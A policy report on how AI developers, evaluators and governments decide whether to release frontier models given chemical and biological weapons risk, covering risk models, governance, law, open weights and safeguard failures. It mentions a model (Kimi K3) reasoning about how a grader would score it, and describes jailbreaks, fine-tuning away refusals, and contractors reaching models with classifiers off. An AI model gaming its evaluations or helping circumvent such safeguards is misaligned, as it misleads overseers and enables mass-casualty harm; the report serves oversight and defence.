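Righetti considers an AI that enables another 10% of science graduates to make a complex virus and also helps plan an attack. Righetti estimates that, without safeguards, it would raise the annual chance of an epidemic from such an attack from 0.15% to 1.0%, and expected deaths from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. Unlike Clymer and colleagues, Righetti assumes that AI would also lead more people to attempt an attack, doubling the share who try among those without a doctorate in laboratory biology.

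Six subject experts and five forecasters with strong track records reviewed Righetti's model and gave their own estimates. Their median estimate of expected deaths with AI was 8,000 a year. It is only mildly reassuring that their medians were similar to the model's, because the reviewers may have anchored on its numbers.

Righetti's 90% range for deaths with AI runs from 1,200 to 305,000 a year, and the reviewers' runs from 550 to 250,000. A developer whose threshold fell within these ranges could not use the estimate alone to decide. Righetti argues that numbers are still useful because they show how uncertain experts are and which assumptions they disagree about, and recommends combining them with qualitative evidence. Earlier work on nuclear terrorism shows the danger of relying on a formula alone, because researchers using similar models reached very different conclusions.

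A developer could use Righetti's model to estimate the first two of the three risk levels, R₀ and R₁, but would still need red-team results for R₂ because the model does not measure safeguards. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) used forecasting to study both the risk and how much safeguards reduce it.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) presents a more detailed model for cybersecurity. It divides the risk into typical kinds of attack and estimates the harm from each without AI. Experts then judge how particular benchmark results would change those estimates. The model separates three effects of AI: attackers succeed more often, launch more attacks, and can reach larger or better-defended victims. Clymer and colleagues' model includes only the higher success rate. *A Methodology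 for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) presents a general method and cites Clymer and colleagues' safety case.

None of these papers provides a ready-made estimate for chemical weapons. A developer would have to build its own, starting with how often people attempt chemical attacks, what usually stops them and how much harm a successful attack causes.

### What developers have used for releases

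As of December 2026, no developer appears to have published a release decision based on a calculation of expected harm. UK AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* presents the safety case as one path among several. A developer can also make an inability argument, or argue that society has become better at withstanding attacks. The uplift model can account for this greater resilience. In the worked example, defences that halved the harm per success would cut the weaker safeguards' uplift from 114 to 57, still just above the threshold.

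*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (July 2026) presents one developer's method for making capability testing more systematic, which breaks uplift into criteria that testers can check separately. The developer applied the method to a model before release, then trained the model against the weaknesses that testing revealed and updated the content filter. Nobody carried out the attack plans that the testers graded, so the results cannot show how often such plans would succeed. To turn the criteria into a level of risk, a developer would still need to estimate how many attackers there are, how persistent they are and how often they would succeed.

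Anthropic's *Risk Report* of February 2026 contains the closest public counterpart to a full safety case for weapons. It explains why each of several ways an attacker could get sustained help is rare or difficult: using a public jailbreak, finding or buying a private one, exploiting a trusted customer's access, stealing the model, or asking a series of harmless-looking questions. Anthropic cites Righetti's model as preliminary evidence that AI could make attacks more likely, but does not estimate the number of attempts, success rates or expected harm. It rates the remaining risk from known weapons "very low but not negligible".

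As part of that argument, Anthropic had expected a public universal jailbreak to be available on at most one day in every five to ten. In the uplift model's worked example, an attacker who made progress on only one day in six would work at a sixth of the speed, giving an uplift of 3. But an attacker could save up questions and ask them all on a day when the jailbreak worked, losing very little time. The argument therefore depends on how much an attacker can gain from a single day's access, and Anthropic has published no figure for that.

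In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that contractors' conversations with its models had run for eleven months without the biological classifiers, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. One of the basic claims, that safeguards will stay in place, had failed. The hypothetical safety case supports that claim by citing written policies and the absence of a capable outsider who wants to remove the safeguards, but neither is evidence that the developer has turned them on itself. A developer should therefore confirm that the classifiers are running on every route to the model.

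Anthropic then changed its rating for February from "very low" to "low". Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, complains that these terms are not strictly defined, which leaves the conclusion "kind of vibey". The same August report breaks the risk from misaligned models into the chance of a problem, the harm it would cause and the share of that harm that would not be prevented. Mowshowitz accepts the arithmetic but doubts that anyone can measure the parts. Outside reviewers can also find fault with a verbal argument, as METR (2026) did when it concluded that a different section of the February report, on AI systems automating research, did not adequately support its finding of very low risk.

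Developers still release models on the basis of such judgements. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 in September 2026, it held its judgement about the model's ability to help develop new weapons "with some uncertainty". An estimate with a range would have shown how uncertain Anthropic was, and how close the upper end came to a level of risk that would have stopped the release.

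## Who decides on release and who checks the decision

Developers decide whether to accept residual risk largely on judgement, so a release decision depends on who makes that judgement and who can overrule it. At OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, the people who approve a release work for the company that wants to sell the model. The companies differ in how many people have to agree and in whether the person who approves the release also runs the testing.

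| Company | Who prepares the case | Who approves the release | Who stands above them |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Staff write reports on capabilities and safeguards, and the Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation | The chief executive or someone the chief executive designates | The board, which can reverse the decision |
| Anthropic | Internal experts | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which usually hear after the approval |
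| Google | Staff who write the safety case | An internal governance body | Not specified |
| Meta | The Director of Alignment and Risk | The Chief AI Officer | The board, through general oversight of compliance |

### How each company reaches its decision

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and advises the company's leadership on whether the safeguards are sufficient. The leadership makes the final decision and can reject the advice. A committee of the board can review the leadership's decision.

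OpenAI also has to write down why it considers the remaining risk acceptable. Under its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets its legal duties, this justification includes foreseeable conditions that could invalidate it. A later reviewer can check the decision against those conditions if OpenAI discloses them.

At Anthropic, experts draft a Risk Report and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead. After approving the report, they send it and the internal criticism to the board and the Trust. The board and the Trust have to approve the report only if a comparison with rivals plays a major role in the decision.

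Anthropic publishes Risk Reports every three to six months rather than with each release. When it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed publicly, it publishes a separate analysis of that model.

The Responsible Scaling Officer also has overlapping duties, overseeing the policy, interpreting it in unclear cases and approving releases under it. Anthropic limits this power by sharing the unredacted report with at least 200 employees and by giving staff more than one person to report breaches to. If the complaint is about the officer, at least one of those people must be a board member. An outside firm also checks roughly once a year whether Anthropic followed its procedures, but not whether its decisions were right.

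Meta most clearly puts the same person in charge of testing and approval. Its Chief AI Officer is responsible for how the company designs and runs its testing and safeguards, supervises the director who carries out that work, and approves the release. The officer and the director also assign the model's risk level before mitigation. Under one passage of Meta's framework, either of them can approve a release, but another passage requires the Chief AI Officer's approval.

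Suppose that a week before a launch, a tester finds that the chemical test set leaves out a step of the threat scenario, and filling the gap would take a month. At Meta, the Chief AI Officer decides whether to wait and is also responsible for the testing that missed the step, and so has two reasons to consider the gap unimportant. Combining the roles makes it clear who is accountable, and the Chief AI Officer will probably know the evidence better than a board member. But Meta could keep those advantages and still let someone outside that chain of command delay a launch.

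Meta has other checks, including a company-wide risk review before launches and an internal governance team that periodically examines risk management. Employees can report violations anonymously, but all reports eventually reach the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk, as well as the governance team. The framework has no separate route for complaints about those two executives.

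Google has been less specific about who decides. The September 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* left the decision on a safety case to an appropriate internal governance body and did not name an officer who signs off on it, so outsiders cannot tell whether the people who approve a model are independent of the people who built it.

### What outside testers may do

The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, test models before release under voluntary agreements. They examine what the developer chooses to share. UK AISI has had deep access to some safeguards, but it is not a regulator and cannot block a release. Its findings affect a launch only if the developer acts on them.

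In autumn 2026, two companies let outside evaluators work inside them. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) describes an arrangement that gives six METR staff employee-like access. Anthropic compares them to the examiners that regulators station inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

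OpenAI followed in November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), each organisation works within a scope agreed with OpenAI and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay in publication.

| Testers | What they may examine | What they may publish | Can they block a release? |
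|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | Models and safeguards that developers share | Findings, often without naming the model | No |
| CAISI | Models that developers share | Some findings; developers describe others in their own reports | No, although the Commerce Department has used other powers |
| METR at Anthropic | The company's work, with access like an employee's | Its own reports, with narrow redactions | No stated power |
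| Four assessors at OpenAI | Matters within an agreed scope | Their own reports, subject to redactions and requests for delay | No stated power |

An embedded evaluator can notice things that a visiting tester would miss, such as a result the company left out of its report or a classifier that somebody switched off. But unlike a bank examiner, who reports to a regulator with power over the bank, METR can only tell Anthropic and the public what it found, so its influence depends on whether anyone responds.

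Criticism published a month after launch may improve the next release decision, but it cannot prevent harm from the model already in use. Evaluators can make their role clearer by publishing the date they gave the company each finding and what the company did about it before release.

The four organisations at OpenAI study matters such as how independently models can act, whether models deceive people, and how models work internally. None is mainly known for work on chemical or biological weapons. They could check whether OpenAI followed its procedure, but judging whether a chemical test set covers the right steps takes different expertise. An assessor should therefore ask which outside specialists examined the weapons evidence rather than assume that the embedded evaluators did.

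Anthropic's rules for outside review have a similar gap. They require full external review only when a Risk Report covers a model that could automate AI research and the report's public version omits information important for judging the risk. A model that crosses only the chemical or biological threshold does not trigger this review, although the Trust can ask for one. In April 2026, Anthropic also gave the Trust the power to approve the reviewers.

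When a full review takes place, the reviewers and their organisation must not have a financial interest in Anthropic. They receive the report with almost no redactions and have 30 days to comment publicly. Anthropic sends them the report within a week of giving it to the board and the Trust, normally after the executives have approved it. The company hopes to complete outside reviews earlier in the process and may later require this.

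### What the law requires

European Union law comes closest to a release gate. The AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". The safety and security chapter of the EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) sets out one way to comply and requires every signatory to assess certain risks, including those from weapons of mass destruction.

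Under the Code's rule on accepting risk, a developer:

1. Defines measurable risk tiers based on what models can do, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. It may use other criteria if tiers do not suit the risk.
2. Explains how it will use them to decide whether the risk is acceptable, with a safety margin for uncertainty.
3. Proceeds with the release only if it finds the risk acceptable. Otherwise it has to add safeguards, restrict the release or withhold the model.

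The developer therefore needs a threshold, but the Code does not set its level or specify how effective safeguards must be. OpenAI uses three tiers for weapons, and Tiers 2 and 3 match the High and Critical thresholds in its own policy. A model that reaches Tier 2 can still be released if OpenAI decides that the risk remaining after safeguards is acceptable.

Companies can choose whether to sign the Code, but the AI Act applies either way. Meta declined to sign in 2025 and has to show compliance by other means. Signatories send the European Commission's AI Office a report on each covered model. They also generally have to bring in independent evaluators, except for models similar to ones already shown to be safe. The Office does not approve models in advance. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers and require them to restrict or withdraw a model.

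California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in force since January 2026, mainly requires disclosure. Large developers must publish a framework explaining how they set thresholds, assess catastrophic risk and review their safeguards before deployment. When they release a new model, they must publish a summary of the risk assessment and describe the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. The law does not specify an acceptable level of risk or a refusal rate that safeguards must reach.

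California requires developers to follow the frameworks they publish, and the state can seek up to $1 million for each violation. The state can therefore enforce a developer's voluntary promise not to release a model above some threshold. This also gives developers a reason to keep their promises vague. A company that released a model with a 95% refusal rate on chemical requests would violate a framework that promised 98%, but it could argue that it had complied with one that promised only "sufficient" safeguards.

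New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The legislature's original bill would have prohibited the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed this prohibition and made the law similar to California's, but with faster reporting of safety incidents and a new state office to oversee developers.

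| Rule | Threshold | Pass mark for safeguards | Can a developer release a model whose risk it finds unacceptable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | The developer must define one | None | No |
| California | The developer must disclose how it sets and uses its own | None | The law does not forbid it, but the developer's own framework may |
| New York, from January 2027 | Similar to California | None | Similar to California |

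The legal definitions of catastrophe also cover smaller attacks than some company policies do. OpenAI's governance framework includes a single incident that kills more than 50 people or causes $1 billion in damage, while its *Preparedness Framework* starts at thousands of deaths or grave injuries. A chemical attack that killed 200 people would count under the first definition but not the second. This difference matters especially for chemical weapons, because their harm does not spread from person to person. An assessor who uses only the company's definition might leave out attacks that the law covers.

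### The US government's interventions in 2026

No federal law sets conditions that AI models must meet before release. In June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order calling for a voluntary framework under which the government could examine leading models up to 30 days before release. The order stated that it did not create a licensing requirement. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wanted the order to make testing compulsory for risks that include biological weapons, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

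On 12 June, the Commerce Department turned to stronger powers, using export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. The models returned on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, an October analysis in Lawfare, describes the result as licensing in practice.

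It is unclear whether chemical or biological risk played any part in either intervention. In November, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* that officials would not disclose how the system worked. Without published criteria, developers cannot tell in advance what evidence would satisfy the government, and outsiders cannot treat the models' return as evidence that their weapons safeguards passed a test.

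On 29 September, six companies signed a White House accord on what the administration calls "super intelligence". The accord provides for internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord is voluntary, though the administration was considering whether to make it binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

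In November, Amodei proposed a more demanding system in which government agencies, or organisations they license, would carry out compulsory tests. The law would also block models that reach certain capability thresholds "without corresponding improvements in safety and security" (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). This would make the release gate a legal requirement, but somebody would still have to decide how much improvement was enough.

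People disagree about whether a federal law should override stricter state laws. In October, Nathan Calvin and other policy researchers criticised a draft federal bill that they believed Anthropic was promoting behind the scenes. They argued that it would override such laws and make it very hard for the federal government to halt a dangerous model, according to 新智元's *Anthropic CEO长文硬刚！自曝雪藏Mythos 4个月，为AI安全自断财路* (2026), a Chinese news report. By the end of November, Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, was arguing that a federal law should be "a floor rather than a ceiling", with states free to go further in most areas.

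### Releases that developers held back or narrowed

Developers have sometimes delayed or limited a release without a government order. Anthropic finished training a Mythos-class model in February 2026 but did not release a model of that class to the public until June. According to 新智元, Amodei said the safeguards against cyberattacks were not ready. In the meantime, a few partners used the model to strengthen their defences. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) also reports the four-month delay, which Amodei cited to defend Anthropic's record.

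That delay was about hacking. The clearest example involving biology is Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released with an overly broad biology classifier. This avoided delaying the whole model, and mainly people with biology questions had to wait. If a developer's safeguards are weak in only one subject, blocking that subject can be a reasonable alternative to refusing the release, as long as the block withstands attempts to bypass it.

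On 30 November, Anthropic announced a broader restriction, pausing the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve, according to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). The pause does not withdraw existing models. Since it concerns general release, it also seems to allow Anthropic to give selected partners access, as it did with Mythos.

Press coverage partly confused this pause with another decision in the same essay. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported that Anthropic has delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model from theft and to improve its alignment. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) is mostly about this training delay, despite its headline. A model that has not been trained has no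 test results, so the delay does not reflect a finding about its weapons risk. The pause on general release is much closer to a release gate than the training delay is.

The pause shows that a developer will sometimes stop without being forced to. Anthropic's new policy did not promise a pause in these circumstances, and earlier in the year Williams and Freund had thought the company unlikely to pause under its old policy. Nolan reported that Anthropic was also moving more than 100 additional employees from the teams that build its models to safety and security work.

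But the executives who chose to pause can also choose when to resume. "Until the filters improve" could mean a small gain on one test or a large gain on all of them. To judge that decision, an outsider would need to know which results Anthropic required, whether it set those requirements before testing, and how the filters performed on chemical requests as well as biological and cyber ones.

### Whether developers should judge themselves

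The main argument against self-assessment is that a company gains revenue and market position from a release, while other people would bear most of the harm from a mistake. Even honest staff may accept weak evidence when a launch is close. They choose the tests, decide when they have tested enough and interpret the results, so a small bias at each step can change the decision.

Competition adds to the pressure. Amodei described six weeks as a very substantial delay because the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. His company's shares rose by roughly 7% after the announcement. This is weak evidence that investors do not always punish caution, because it is only one day's price and the company had been listed for less than two weeks.

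Legal liability gives developers another reason to be careful, since they may have to pay for harm they cause. It works less well for rare catastrophes, because the damage may exceed what a company can pay and a court may struggle to establish how much one model contributed to an attack. Amodei wants regulation in addition to liability. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees, arguing that liability alone is not enough because "The incentives do not line up." He also considers even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate", so he does not expect much from other companies copying them.

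Anthropic accepts part of the argument against self-assessment. Its policy says that the best long-term arrangement is probably outside governance, in which third parties decide which developers must make a case for safety and whether each case is adequate. That position makes it hard for Anthropic to claim that its own approval is conclusive.

There are also good reasons to leave much of the work with developers. Their staff know how they built the model, which tests gave misleading results and how the safeguards fit together. They can change a classifier or stop a launch within hours, while an agency might take weeks to understand the problem. Weapons assessments also contain sensitive details, which each additional reviewer could leak.

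Outside review is still immature. Anthropic calls its own programme an experiment because there are "no well-established organizations or procedures" for this kind of work. An inexperienced reviewer might approve a weak case or demand useless tests. A government could also use its power over releases for political or commercial reasons. In June, officials forced the withdrawal of two models under a system whose workings they would not disclose, which strengthens that concern.

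These arguments mostly support letting developers run the tests and write the safety case, and give much less support to letting them decide whether that case is good enough. A reviewer with the full evidence and enough expertise in the relevant weapons can question the developer's conclusion without repeating every experiment. The danger of arbitrary government decisions is a reason to publish the criteria and allow appeals, but it does not show that developers should have the final say.

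Outside review before approval need not take long. Anthropic gives its external reviewers 30 days, and the June order allows the government up to 30 days before a release. Both periods are shorter than the six weeks Anthropic delayed its training, and much shorter than the four months it held back Mythos.

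## How a passed gate can stop holding

A release decision covers one model in one product, against the attackers the developer assumed in its tests. The model, the product and the attackers can all change after launch.

| What the finding assumes | What can undo it |
|---|---|
| Only the developer holds the model's parameters, or weights | The developer publishes the weights, or someone steals them |
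| Users reach the model through the product the red team attacked | The developer adds tools, an interface for programmers or fine-tuning |
| Attackers know no better methods than the red team did | Someone finds a new jailbreak |
| The safeguards are running on every route to the model | A setting or a mistake turns them off |

### Open weights

Anyone who downloads a model's weights can leave out the developer's classifiers and train away the refusals. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* says that the developer also gives up the ability to detect misuse, improve the safeguards, control access and withdraw the model. *ABC-Bench* (2026), which tests AI agents on biology tasks, calls for particular care with open-weight models for the same reasons. The developer has to finish its assessment before publishing the weights and test versions of the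 model altered as an attacker might alter them.

OpenAI did this before it released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. According to its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company asked whether attackers could fine-tune the model to High capability in biology and chemistry, or in cybersecurity, and whether the release would significantly advance what open models can do in biology.

In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned gpt-oss to make it harmful. They assumed an attacker with technical expertise, good training software and millions of dollars' worth of computing, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. They first trained the model to comply with unsafe requests, after which it refused almost none of them and kept its general abilities. For biology, they also trained it to use a web browser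 and gave it specialist material, including laboratory protocols with deliberate mistakes for it to find.

The team compared this version with three open-weight models and with a helpful-only version of o3, which OpenAI had judged to be below High.

| Test | Compared with o3 | Compared with open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Unwritten laboratory knowledge | One point better | About the same as Kimi K2 |
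| Finding errors in protocols | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Written questions about creating a biological threat | Worse | No clear difference from any of the three |
| Troubleshooting experiments | Worse | Significantly better |

In four further tests with SecureBio, the fine-tuned model did about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss did not reach High capability even after this training. On most of the biology tests, at least one other open-weight model already scored at or near the level of the version OpenAI planned to release.

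### Objections to the worst-case test

Scoring below o3 is only mildly reassuring, because OpenAI had described its earlier models as "on the cusp" of High a few weeks before, when it launched ChatGPT agent. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that more training data, better tools or restoring the documents OpenAI had filtered out might have improved the model further. OpenAI had also roughly halved several biology datasets before training, but gpt-oss did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a similar model trained without that cut.

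The evidence on chemistry is much weaker than the Safety Advisory Group's conclusion suggests. That conclusion covered chemical weapons as well as biological ones, and the team included some chemistry questions in the training material, but all eight tests were about biology.

Another weakness of the comparison is that the team did not fine-tune the rival open models. It therefore probably underestimated them and overstated how much gpt-oss added, which makes the test more cautious.

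The result also reflects what attackers could do in August 2025. OpenAI can reassess a closed model when fine-tuning methods improve, but it cannot take back gpt-oss. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* warns that AI agents can help people remove safeguards from open biological models. One company's new agent could therefore weaken the protections on a model another company released years earlier.

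Wallace and colleagues warn that risk creep could take open models to High or Critical capability. Meta's case for releasing its open-weight Code World Model shows how this could happen. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* concludes that the release was unlikely to add catastrophic risk because the model scored at or below comparable open models, including OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. OpenAI had itself justified gpt-oss partly by comparing it with existing open models.

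### What evaluators found in 2026

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) describes GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, as probably the most capable open-weight model at that time. CAISI rated it about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, from December 2025. On one set of graduate-level science questions, GLM-5.2 scored 91.4%, compared with 90.9% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 95.5% for GPT-5.5.

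In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 had weaker safeguards than the US models. It answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail, though less often than the other Chinese models tested. Public jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. But CAISI tested only what people could get by prompting the model, and anyone running GLM-5.2 on their own hardware can remove its refusals. CAISI graded whether the model complied and how much detail it gave, but didn't check whether the answers were correct.

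The nonprofit SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on biological and cyber tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. GLM-5.2 did not refuse any of SaferAI's dual-use biology tasks. Z.ai had published no safety framework for the model.

The evidence on Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July, is more indirect. LatchBio's *Surfacing Benchmark-Maxxing in Kimi-K3* reports that it scored close to Claude Opus 4.6 on tests of drug research and biological data analysis. But the model spent much of its reasoning on how a "grader" might score it, even when there was none, so its scores may overstate its abilities. The joint British and American test, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), focused on hacking.

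None of these evaluators reported testing whether models help with chemical weapons. The closest public evidence is Meta's April comparison, in which the strongest open-weight model nearly matched Muse Spark on the chemical tasks.

### Stolen weights

A thief who copies a closed model's weights can run the model without classifiers, account checks or bans. If the thief publishes the weights, anyone can do the same. Developers therefore make security part of the release decision. Meta uses a model's risk level before mitigation to decide which security measures must be in place before the company considers deployment.

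Anthropic paired its ASL-3 safeguards against misuse with a security standard for the model weights. The standard is meant to stop criminal gangs, terrorist groups, corporate spies and most insiders, but not the most sophisticated insiders or a state that specifically targets Anthropic.

These attackers are far more capable than the novices in most weapons scenarios, because the thief need not be the one who misuses the model. A criminal group with no interest in weapons could sell the weights to someone who wants them for that purpose. A state might keep a stolen model to itself but could still use it in its own weapons programme.

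The same calculation applies to leaked weights as to shared jailbreaks. In the uplift model's worked example, the release with the strongest safeguards would fail if the weights had more than about a 14% chance of leaking to every attacker at the start of the year.

Google recommends a security level for each capability threshold but allows two alternatives. It may accept security that matches or exceeds what protects other models with similar capabilities or risks. If the whole industry protects its weights badly, matching that standard provides little safety. Google may also decide that the benefits of publishing the weights exceed the risks, in which case protecting them from theft no longer matters.

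### Changes to the product

A developer can raise the risk without training a new model.

| Change | Why the old result may no longer apply |
|---|---|
| Search or software tools | The model can look up or calculate things it did not know |
| An interface for programmers | Attackers can automate their requests and build their own tools around the model |
| Fine-tuning access | Customers can weaken the refusals, even by accident |
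| A stronger reasoning mode | The same weights can solve harder problems |
| Image or audio input | A user can show the model a failed experiment instead of describing it |

Meta's framework calls for a new preparedness report when changes to a released model materially increase its abilities in the relevant areas. Its examples include new tools, software that lets the model act as an agent, and new kinds of input or output. It also calls for a new report after a large increase in training compute or when a model crosses a risk threshold. Meta promises to update an existing report after a major incident, or when it gives a model more "affordances", for example by moving from a closed release to an open one.

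Google's rule for new versions applies only if the version has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better, and Google also believes that the increase could undermine its reasons for accepting the risk. After each round of further training, Google compares the model's size, type of input and general test scores with those of the last version it fully assessed. This comparison should catch a stronger reasoning mode, but it may miss fine-tuning access, which can make an unchanged model more dangerous. OpenAI's framework lists fine-tuning access and the release of weights among the changes that can require a new assessment.

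A new version can also lose protection without gaining ability. In *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report*, SecureBio (2026) describes asking OpenAI's model for help evading the screening of DNA orders. With the biological classifiers off, an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra refused only 2.1% of the requests, whereas previous pre-release versions had refused all of them. Its scores on biological knowledge had changed little overall, so a rule that required new tests only when capability rose might not have triggered one.

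SecureBio reported its preliminary findings on 30 October and received updated versions on 6 November. With the classifiers off, the updated model refused every request, and OpenAI released it on 17 November. Versions with the full production safeguards had refused throughout, so most users would have had some protection even without the update. But a customer with approved access, or an attacker who got past the classifiers, would have had a model that rarely refused. Developers should therefore test each safeguard layer separately on every new version, even when its capabilities have barely changed.

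### New attacks and repairs

Developers of closed models usually respond to a new jailbreak by patching the safeguards, as Anthropic does with its rapid fixes. Anthropic's bounty programme, its monitoring and government testers all help to find jailbreaks. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* reports that the government testers found weaknesses both before and after deployment, and that the company used these findings to strengthen the classifiers.

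How much a jailbreak matters depends on how long attackers can use it. If jailbreaks do not overlap, then

share of days exposed = new jailbreaks per day × (days to notice + days to repair)

Suppose a new jailbreak appears every 60 days, and the developer takes 10 days to notice it and 5 to repair it. Attackers then have a working jailbreak on 25% of days. Halving the repair time reduces this to about 21%, while halving the time to notice reduces it to about 17%. In this example, spending on bounties and monitoring would help more than spending on faster patches.

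When a repair will take too long, the developer can restrict access. It can send all requests on a subject to a weaker model, turn off a tool, limit the model to approved users or withdraw it. Anthropic's forced withdrawal of two models in June 2026 showed that a company can remove a closed model from public use. The developer should decide before launch which findings would lead to which restriction, because the commercial cost of restricting a popular model will make the decision harder later.

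Some repairs take much longer than Anthropic's or OpenAI's. In July 2026 the security company Mindgard got two of Moonshot's models, Kimi K2.6 and K3 Swarm, to explain how to make biological weapons. The BBC's *Chinese AI tool told researchers how to make bioweapons* (Vallance, 2026) reported that Moonshot was still conducting an internal review in late September. Mindgard did not claim to have tested whether the instructions would work. A patch could protect Moonshot's own service, but not copies of an open-weight model that people had already downloaded.

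### Safeguards that were off

The longest documented failure was an eleven-month gap in Anthropic's biological classifiers, from May 2025 to April 2026, on the platforms where contractors rate and test its models. The cause was a software setting intended for internal use, not a jailbreak. It turned off both blocking and logging, so the usual monitoring could not detect the gap. About 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web.

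Outside companies had vetted the contractors, and many of these companies could not reliably screen out even the kind of attacker the classifiers were meant to stop. Anthropic conceded that such an attacker could probably have got a job at one of them.

After finding the gap, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 read everything the contractors had written. It flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of these, and all but 62 of the other 440 came from deliberate red-teaming. Staff read those 62 and a random 30 of the red-teaming conversations, and found no clearly concerning misuse. This is fairly good evidence that nobody got extensive help, but it depends on how well Sonnet 5 identified dangerous conversations. Anthropic concluded that other similar failures were more likely to exist than it had previously thought.

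Contractors exploited a second weakness on the same platforms. A few obtained a key that let them use models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, which ran without the biological classifiers for about two weeks. Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip in April 2026, contained the incident within 90 minutes, and closed the route the same day. The route had been open for several weeks, but nobody took any model weights.

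In both cases, most of the exposure came before Anthropic knew about the problem. In the simulation by Clymer and colleagues, risk crossed the threshold three months after a universal jailbreak appeared, and the contractor gap lasted eleven months. To find such gaps sooner, developers can regularly send known test requests through every route to the model, including staff and contractor routes, and check that the classifiers block them.

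### Whether open models make gates pointless

If anyone can download a capable model, a gate on a closed one may stop only the people who follow the rules. Tech Times' *AI Export Controls Fail Their First Real Test* (2026) makes this argument about hacking. GLM-5.2 appeared the day after the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and no export order could stop people from downloading it. The same reasoning applies to weapons. The operator of the chikungunya platform that Anthropic banned was already sending requests that Claude would refuse to more permissive models.

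One reply is that the closed models are better. On a test of building software exploits, CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 21.4% and Mythos Preview at 57.2%. UK AISI put the leading open models 4 to 7 months behind closed ones on hacking, but warned against drawing conclusions about other abilities. SaferAI's estimate of a few months suggests a similar gap in biology. The platform's operator also regained access to Claude within days of the ban, which suggests the more permissive models were not a full substitute.

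Although open models are a few months behind, they may already give attackers substantial help with known weapons. GLM-5.2 is about as capable as a model from December 2025 in CAISI's overall comparison, which did not measure weapons-related ability. Months before that date, Anthropic and OpenAI could no longer rule out that their own models gave such help. Their lag matters more for new kinds of weapon, since Anthropic judged in 2026 that even its best models had not crossed the capability threshold for those.

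Another reply is that open models are harder to use, but this obstacle is shrinking. Running a large one privately takes expensive chips and some skill, which many novices lack. However, Wallace and colleagues note that people already publish versions of open models that don't refuse requests, and companies rent access to open models by the hour or by the token. UK AISI estimated that a long hacking test cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $85 with Claude Opus 4.6. The difficulty of using open models probably protects against casual misuse for now, but a gate shouldn't depend on it.

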